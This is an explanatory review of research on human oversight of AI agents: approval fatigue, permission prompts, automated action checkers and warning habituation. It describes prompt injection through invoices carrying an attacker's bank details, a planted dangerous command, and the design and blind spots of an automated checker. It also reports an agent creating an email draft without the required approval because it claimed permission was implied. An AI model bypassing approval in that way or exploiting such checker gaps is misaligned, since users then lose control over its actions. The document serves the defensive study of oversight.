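People tend to accept wrong output even from software that has no fluent language or friendly manner. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes older studies in which people who wrote their own spreadsheets were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Simply seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers made them more confident in it.

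HAT-Lab participants gave several reasons for not looking further. One checked only "the first few things" and trusted the rest once those matched. A teacher who had believed that AI output needed double or triple checking decided after the experiment that "this was just fine". These comments cannot show how common each reason is, but they do show how an experience that seemed uneventful can persuade someone to check less next time, even if it seemed that way only because they missed the attack.

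### Checking without finding the mistake

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had recently done well. Some chose to check less, while others realised only later that they had. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

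The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and was explained in a comment. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants easily found the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it, so people's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the work is right.

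In one task resembling bookkeeping, the agent's code was supposed to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example did not reveal the mistake, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another, in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

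In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, so lack of effort does not explain most of the failures. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of these they did not understand it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise found that developers treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

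Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished good checking from bad.

None of these defects came from an attacker, and everyone in the experiment could program in Python. An attacker might hide a change more carefully than the researchers did, and a lay user could not inspect the code. However, the bookkeeper could check a summary in the same targeted way, for example by picking a supplier who had issued a refund and calculating that supplier's balance from the invoices.

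### Does expertise help?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical experts are worse at noticing that someone has misled an agent. They suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and take its way of working for granted. The figures offer weak support:

| Warning | Noticed by technical experts | Noticed by other participants |
|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
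| Constant reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The gaps all point the same way, but they are small, and the paper gives no significance test for them. In one of two coding tasks the paper highlights, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users. In the other, which involved judging a job candidate's code, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of general users noticed. But the researchers gave these tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the "general users" probably knew some programming too, and the results don't show that lay people are better at spotting attacks on agents.

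In the programming experiment, skill seemed to help people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no difference, which suggests that people do not learn to check an agent's work just by using agents often.

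The two findings may be compatible. Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether programmers could find mistakes in code, while most of the HAT-Lab attacks had nothing to do with technical knowledge. If expertise helps mainly with mistakes in one's own field, the bookkeeper should be fairly good at spotting an impossible total but no better than anyone else at noticing that the agent has sent an email to a stranger.

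Li and colleagues put more weight on a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. Participants who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), and more of them had already had problems with it (81% against 65%). However, when the researchers analysed the results by task, initial trust made no difference. People who distrusted a particular agent's output were more likely to report something unusual (23.2% against 7.0%), but they rated their trust after the task, so noticing the problem could have caused the distrust.

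Participants' confidence in their own ability did not predict whether they noticed attacks. Before HAT-Lab, about three quarters were very or extremely confident that they could identify problems in AI output. This group noticed attacks in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for less confident participants.

### Do people learn from a failure?

HAT-Lab's creators propose using it as a "security flight simulator" that makes people more careful by exposing them to a harmless attack. More than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, and 84.5% of all participants were likely to recommend the experiment for teaching AI safety. But people stated these intentions just after a researcher had shown them an attack. Nobody tested whether they later noticed more attacks or began to reject good work. The 90% figure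 also excludes everyone who noticed nothing, the people who would need the training most.

The programming experiment gives better evidence because it measured what people did after feedback. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. More of them recognised the defect the second time, although they did not check more often. The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

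Any extra caution after a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a bookkeeper who catches the agent in a mistake may go back to skimming its summaries after one good result.

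### When the steps look reasonable

Many agents display a record of their steps so that users can check them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records help people find mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

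In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, it could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

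The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. Each display came with different tasks, so the display may not explain the whole difference. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with this display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful improvement. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent classified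 a requirement as met.

A record of steps would be even less useful for spotting the false invoice. It might show that the agent opened each PDF, extracted the amount and bank details, and sorted the results by supplier. All of that could be true and sensible even if one PDF contained an attacker's account number.

### Watching an agent at work

A person supervising an agent as it works could stop it before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with "dark patterns", which are designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item that appears in the shopping basket. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on another eight. To supervise it, they watched recordings, which they could pause, and skipped a recording if they disagreed with what the agent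 was doing.

The paper says that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in only ten, with a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. The largest gain was for boxes ticked in advance, which 33% of people working alone avoided, compared with 80% of those supervising. On a site that made registration look compulsory, avoidance was lower with supervision, at 25% compared with 40%. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by around nine percentage points.

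The agent itself helped avoid some of the tricks. The researchers chose Operator because it had done best in an earlier experiment without supervision, avoiding 11 of the 16 designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Participants could also avoid a trick by ending the task, and many did as soon as the agent behaved unexpectedly. This is safe, but it leaves the work undone, and the person may never learn what the trick was.

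Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones", and another realised on returning to the site that they would have chosen a different product. Participants reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and the web page, often missing actions.

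Tang and colleagues found that people almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, though the participants saw only eight recordings and knew that researchers were observing them. Between these requests, they mostly accepted what the agent did. A bookkeeper watching the agent sort invoices might therefore look closely at a request to send the summary but never open the invoice the agent had skipped.

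## Do permission prompts protect people?

In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people paid close attention to confirmation requests, but that attention may not last when an agent makes hundreds of them. A permission prompt protects people only if they read it, understand what the action would do and refuse when they should. Phone users had trouble with the first two steps long before AI agents existed.

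### Permission screens on phones

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or the ability to send text messages, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether anyone used these screens, by surveying 308 Android users and observing 25 others as they installed apps on their own phones. The 25 did not know that the researchers were interested in security.

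In both studies, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. In the laboratory study, that was four of the 24 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify. Ten others knew the screen listed permissions but did not look at them, and the remaining ten (42%) had never noticed them.

Few people understood the permissions. Survey respondents each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed and got 21% right on average. Only eight of 302 (about 3%) answered all three correctly. The marking was strict, but the mistakes could still matter. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

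People also struggled to tell what an app could not do. In the lab, Felt's team asked each person whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine of 25 answered correctly. To be sure that it couldn't, they would have had to know that one of Android's 134 permissions at the time was a separate permission for text messages, and that it was missing from the app's list.

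Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them said they used to read them. Felt and colleagues suspected that these three had seen too many warnings, because about 90% of apps showed them. This is an example of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times. Researchers call it approval fatigue when it leads people to approve an agent's permission prompts without reading them.

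The screens helped a minority. Five of the 25 people could describe a specific time when permissions had put them off an app, although two of the five understood permissions very poorly. Felt's team recommended dropping warnings about low-risk permissions and having the remaining warnings describe what could go wrong instead of naming the part of the phone involved.

### An experiment with people outside the software industry

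An agent's prompt has an advantage over the Android list because it appears when the agent is about to act and concerns one action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such prompts protect people who do not work in software. The 113 participants, all adults in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting email, travelling to an airport and finishing their trip plans.

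The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action but were not told which ones were overreach.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of every action (34 people):** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
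- **Escalating review (44 people):** a model had checked the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and passed ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran automatically.

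| | Approval of every action | Escalating review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with escalating review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

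### Why the rules blocked so little

A standing rule settles a decision in advance only if it is "allow" or "never". The 35 participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or two thirds. Together, the participants and their rules blocked 97 of the 245 actions.

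"Ask" was often a reasonable choice because one rule had to cover very different actions. The rule on deleting, for example, covered both a duplicate itinerary that the assistant was supposed to delete and an old work timesheet that it was not. But this doesn't fully explain the preference for "ask". Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", though they did not know which actions were coming.

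It is harder to explain why people with standing rules approved more of what they were asked about. They had the highest approval rate for all seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Escalating review | Standing rules (prompts only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
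| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the prompts went to less cautious people. But even when everyone is counted, 19 of 35 people (54%) in the standing-rules group let the assistant read their private messages, either through a prompt or an "allow" rule, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that approved every action.

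Perhaps people who wrote rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, and took each prompt as a sign that the rules were working. Yan's data cannot test this, but they do show that people departed from their earlier answers. Before the simulation, participants said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, participants with standing rules received a prompt about an action for which they had answered "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

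### How far to trust Yan's result

Yan, the study's only author, assigned the first participants to groups at random but put all the later ones in the standing-rules group because it was too small. The later recruits do not seem to have caused the result. Among the 94 people assigned at random, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

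Nobody actually paid for the lounge pass or had their messages read, either, and people might be more careful with their own money and data. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts.

Approving overreach may also not always be a mistake. A traveller who had not thought of insurance may be glad that the assistant suggested it, and a call to confirm a flight seems harmless. Without that call, people approved 32% of the overreach prompts when they had to approve every action, 40% with escalating review and 61% with standing rules, so the order of the three conditions does not depend on it. But Yan's main figure measures how often the assistant stayed within its task, not how often it would have harmed someone.

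### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment with its programming agent, Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

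The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Claude Code's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor decided when to plant the command. If some people had longer sessions than others, they may also have differed in other ways.

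Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the decision, and instructions hidden in a file do not reach the checking model directly. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

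The checker did less well on 52 real cases of overreach, missing 17% of them. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The comparison with human testers calls for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. The task was coding, so the figures are weak evidence of how a bookkeeper would respond to a plain request to send an email. The testers were not risking their own files, and they may have wanted to finish the job and get paid.

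Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different or riskier work.

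### Would a person and an automated check do better together?

It may seem safest to have both a person and a model check every action. Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate how much the person would add:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

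If either one could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The automated check alone stopped 937 (89.0%).

The testers added so little partly because they blocked few commands overall, but they were also less likely to catch the commands that the model missed. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the model blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Perhaps some of the commands that both missed looked harmless.

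To catch those six commands, people would have to answer every prompt, and that seems to make them stop reading. They might also read less carefully if they knew a model was checking too. But the calculation reflects how these testers behaved, and a person who read each prompt closely could catch more.

### Blocking an action or handing it back

Automated review did well in Anthropic's study, where it could block actions, but poorly in Yan's, where it could only refer them to participants. Although Yan's model flagged all seven overreaching actions, participants approved 46% of them.

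Blocking can also stop actions the user needs. If Yan's model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have prevented all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions: moving an advertising email to the trash, deleting the duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport. Claude Code reduces this problem by letting the task continue after a block and returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

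The two studies also gave the models different problems. A clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than an unrequested but possibly welcome offer of travel insurance.

The human results differed even more. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, and seven of their 18 prompts concerned overreach. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts, which is probably closer to everyday use.

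The wording may also have mattered, because Yan described each action in plain language, while a programming agent's prompts often show only a command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files involved prompts that did not make clear how the user's files would be affected.

Automated review protects some agents from prompt injection more than others. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each on several agents. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automated review. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without review and never with it, so there were few successful attacks for review to prevent. The test did not include the safeguards built into either company's browser extension.

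### What is worth asking about?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole job, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They lose little by rejecting it because the agent hasn't started. A permission prompt during the work concerns a single step whose purpose may be unclear, and refusing could spoil the result.

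The 39% suggests that people read plans, but not that they would catch an attack in one. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another way of doing the job.

A plan may also come too early to reveal the danger. The bookkeeper could approve a sensible plan to read the invoices, sort them and email a summary to the owner, but the agent would not yet have read the invoice with the hidden instruction. Approving the plan would help only if something later checked the agent's actions against it. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping limits in place when an agent changes its plan, and separating what it may do from what the user asked for. For example, the bookkeeper's agent may have permission to send email, but the bookkeeper asked for only one email, to the owner.

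*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before important work begins and asking again if the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points reduced the time needed by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment concerned efficiency, so it doesn't show whether such checks would stop an attacker.

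A prompt for every invoice the agent opens would waste the bookkeeper's attention. A prompt before the agent emails someone new or permanently deletes a file would be more useful, and the bookkeeper would be more likely to notice it if there were few others.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

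Yan's participants seem much more cautious, with only ten "allow" rules out of 140. But they wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas many of the programmers had been answering prompts for some time. People who start with "ask" might also switch to "allow" once they tire of the questions, which a one-day simulation could not show.

Yan proposes narrower rules as an alternative. If a user repeatedly approves emails to the same person, the software could offer to allow them from then on, but keep asking about new recipients. For an action that is easy to undo, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan did not test either idea.

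### How permission systems turn a wish into a limit

A rule such as "never share my bank details" has to pass through several steps before it restricts an agent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They classified the systems by how users state their wishes, how software turns these into rules, and how it enforces the rules:

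| Step | Main approaches |
|---|---|
| The user states a wish | Ordinary language; a fixed choice such as "always" or "never"; a structured rule; program code |
| The software turns it into a rule | Uses the user's choice exactly; converts it by a fixed procedure; has a model interpret it; has a model predict it from the task or earlier behaviour |
| Something enforces the rule | Conventional software; a model that judges each action; the user, who decides each time |

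Most people find it easiest to describe permissions in ordinary language, but a model then has to interpret what they write. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask for access to the calendar "for July to see my schedule", and a model drafts a precise permission for them to check. The user can still be surprised later, because removing one permission may not end the agent's access if another covers the same data.

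The interpretation can also be wrong. Separately from the experiment with participants, Yan built software that uses a model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category.

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demand little of the user, state rules precisely and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 systems they examined fully met all three criteria. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

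The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated check they could barely see or control. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had set that tool to "Needs approval". Its stated reason was that their request had implied permission. The researchers also found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an agent's access to a folder in an existing session. They ran these tests in May and June 2026, before Anthropic merged Cowork into its main app, so the details may have changed. More broadly, they worry that frequent prompts can make users seem to be in control while the software makes some of the decisions itself.

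### Predicting what a user would choose

Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer some of the prompts for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* argues that something like this is necessary, because an agent may need many pieces of data that nobody can list in advance. Participants in the study answered "always", "this time", "not this time" or "never" for each piece of data. The researchers used these answers to build a system that predicts a person's choices from their own earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

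The system predicted 85.1% of the choices correctly, and 94.4% of those in the quarter of cases where it was most confident. But a system that always predicted "always share" would have been right 69% of the time. The test also left out the "this time" answers, which probably include many of the hardest cases. For payment details the accuracy was only 59.1%, mainly because the system withheld data that the participant would have shared, which is safer than sharing data the participant would have withheld.

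A system can correctly predict what a user would share and still make a bad decision. Participants often agreed to share data that the task did not require, and did so about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary. A system trained on these choices would learn to overshare in the same way, and would do so without asking. Training it on the decisions of people with approval fatigue could be worse, because it would learn to approve nearly everything.

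### The case for keeping human approval

Permission prompts are weak, but they stop some unwanted actions. In Yan's simulation, people who had to approve every action blocked more than half of the seven overreach actions, all of which would have gone ahead without any checks.

Users also can't rely on an agent to stop itself. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on tasks where completing a form would cause harm. When the researchers showed the pages to models with extended reasoning and asked whether to proceed, the answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. But asking agents a similar question during the task reduced harmful actions by only 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and 11.5 with it. The answer was rarely to stop if the agent had read the crucial fact several screens earlier. These results are a strong reason to have a check outside the agent,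 though that check could be another model instead of a person.

A person is most useful when the decision depends on what they want or on something only they know. Participants in Tang's study were frustrated when the agent chose between several acceptable options without consulting them. The automated check in Claude Code similarly had trouble determining what the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes work and is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt.

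For example, the automated check would probably let the bookkeeper's summary through even if it contained an attacker's bank details. The bookkeeper may be the only one who could recognise the mistake, but a prompt that showed only the recipient's address would give them no reason to object.

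## Which warnings and visual cues change what people do?

A better prompt might show the bookkeeper the whole summary, or highlight a recipient they have never written to. Most of the evidence on whether such changes help comes from web browsers, and much less comes from agents. Browsers have warned people about dangerous websites for many years, and their makers can count, across millions of real computers, how often people turn back.

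### Warnings that interrupt

For *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) invited 60 people in Pittsburgh to what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase they checked their email and found a fake message, made to look as if it came from the same shop, that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. All but two people followed at least one of the links.

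What they saw next depended on their browser:

| Warning | People in group | People who entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: a box over a dimmed page, with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: a full-page warning with the same choice | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: a pop-up box with no choice or advice | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The pop-up had no measurable benefit. It could take five seconds to appear, and if someone had started typing by then, their next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once.

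Internet Explorer's full-page warning made people stop and choose, but it failed for nearly half of the people who saw it. Ten of the 19 said they had seen it before, compared with four of the 20 who saw Firefox's warning. People who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. Internet Explorer used a similar page for less serious problems, such as an expired security certificate. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

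A warning could protect people who did not understand it. Two participants closed Internet Explorer's warning without reading it and clicked the link again, four or five times, before deciding that the site was broken. They were safe because closing the warning kept them off the fake site. Of those who obeyed a warning, 32% still thought that the shop had sent the email and would now cancel their order.

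A bookkeeper who stops an agent from sending a suspicious email might not realize that an invoice caused it, and the agent would read that invoice again next time. An alert should therefore identify the file as well as stop the action.

Interrupting people also seems to help with agents, but less. HAT-Lab's participants noticed more attacks with an interrupting alert than with a one-time notice, but even with the interrupting alert they missed three quarters of the attacks.

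### What people did with millions of real warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often Firefox and Chrome users "clicked through" warnings, meaning they continued to the site despite the warning. They analysed 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing to check the impression from laboratory studies that people ignore nearly all warnings.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
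|---|---|---|
| Site with malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at browser warnings, except at Chrome's SSL warning. A browser shows an SSL warning when it cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. An attacker on the network can cause this, but often the website is just badly configured. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always right, so people may have learned which warnings to believe. But false alarms are not the whole explanation, because people responded very differently to the two browsers' SSL warnings.

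Part of that gap comes from which warnings were counted in each browser. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Someone who obeyed the warning for one site and clicked through to another site on nine visits would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures leave out warnings that people would probably have obeyed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. An agent's approval rate similarly depends on which actions trigger a prompt, so a difference between two products' rates is weak evidence about the design of their prompts.

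Click-through rates were lower in the field than in laboratories. In one earlier experiment, 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning on their bank's website. In a survey afterwards, 46% said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. For the same reasons, people may behave differently in simulations with agents, such as HAT-Lab and Yan's, than they would in real use.

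Download warnings show a similar contrast between everyday use and the laboratory. A Microsoft employee reported that fewer than 5% of people clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads, while 81% of participants in a 2012 laboratory study ignored a download warning. The two warnings were different, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened the technical details. If an agent's prompt put the recipient's address or a change of bank details behind a "More information" link, almost nobody would see it.

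Chrome users also paid less attention to warnings about the most common SSL error. They clicked through 81.8% of these warnings and dealt with about half of them within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a less common error, they clicked through 57.4% of the warnings and dealt with about half within 2.7 seconds. This fits habituation, though the errors may also have occurred on different kinds of site.

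Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users and people testing early versions of browsers, who probably knew more about computers than most, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other users did. Egelman and colleagues saw the same tendency among the Internet Explorer users they studied.

### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. The old text described a certificate from an issuer the operating system did not trust. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced it with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details.

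The new text did little to improve understanding. The researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each with a picture of a warning. One question, which had two possible answers, asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, compared with 37.7% with the old text. Random guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers.

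Another question was what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, whichever warning text they saw. Most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

The researchers also changed the design. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They then showed different versions to users of Chrome's test releases:

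| Text | Design | People turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not seem to explain the result, especially since most users saw at most one SSL warning a month.

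The experiment cannot separate the effect of the blue button from that of the hidden link. Extra clicks may have contributed little. Akhawe and Felt found that people bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. Felt and colleagues cite other experiments in which such hurdles had an effect of between 2% and 15%.

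Felt's team call this approach "opinionated design" because the layout steers people towards one choice. It suits browser warnings because the cautious choice is always to leave the site. But it also leads some people to leave harmless sites, and the team could not tell how many of the warnings concerned real attacks.

Most of an agent's permission prompts differ from browser warnings because the user usually needs the action. If every prompt had a bright "Deny" button and a hidden "Allow" link, users would soon learn to click the link automatically. The design would make more sense for a rare alert that is usually right, such as one about an unrequested email to a stranger. For everyday prompts, people have to understand the action well enough to choose, and the browser redesign did least to improve understanding.

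### Why people stop seeing a warning

Habituation to warnings begins very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

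In another imaging experiment, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same decline for pictures of ordinary software, although it was more severe for security warnings. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign that users are lazy or careless. If they are right, telling people to pay more attention to prompts probably won't help much.

Brain activity does not show whether people make worse decisions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment that tested this with students on their own Android phones. Every weekday, participants chose three of ten apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told participants that they had no connection with it and could not vouch for its apps.

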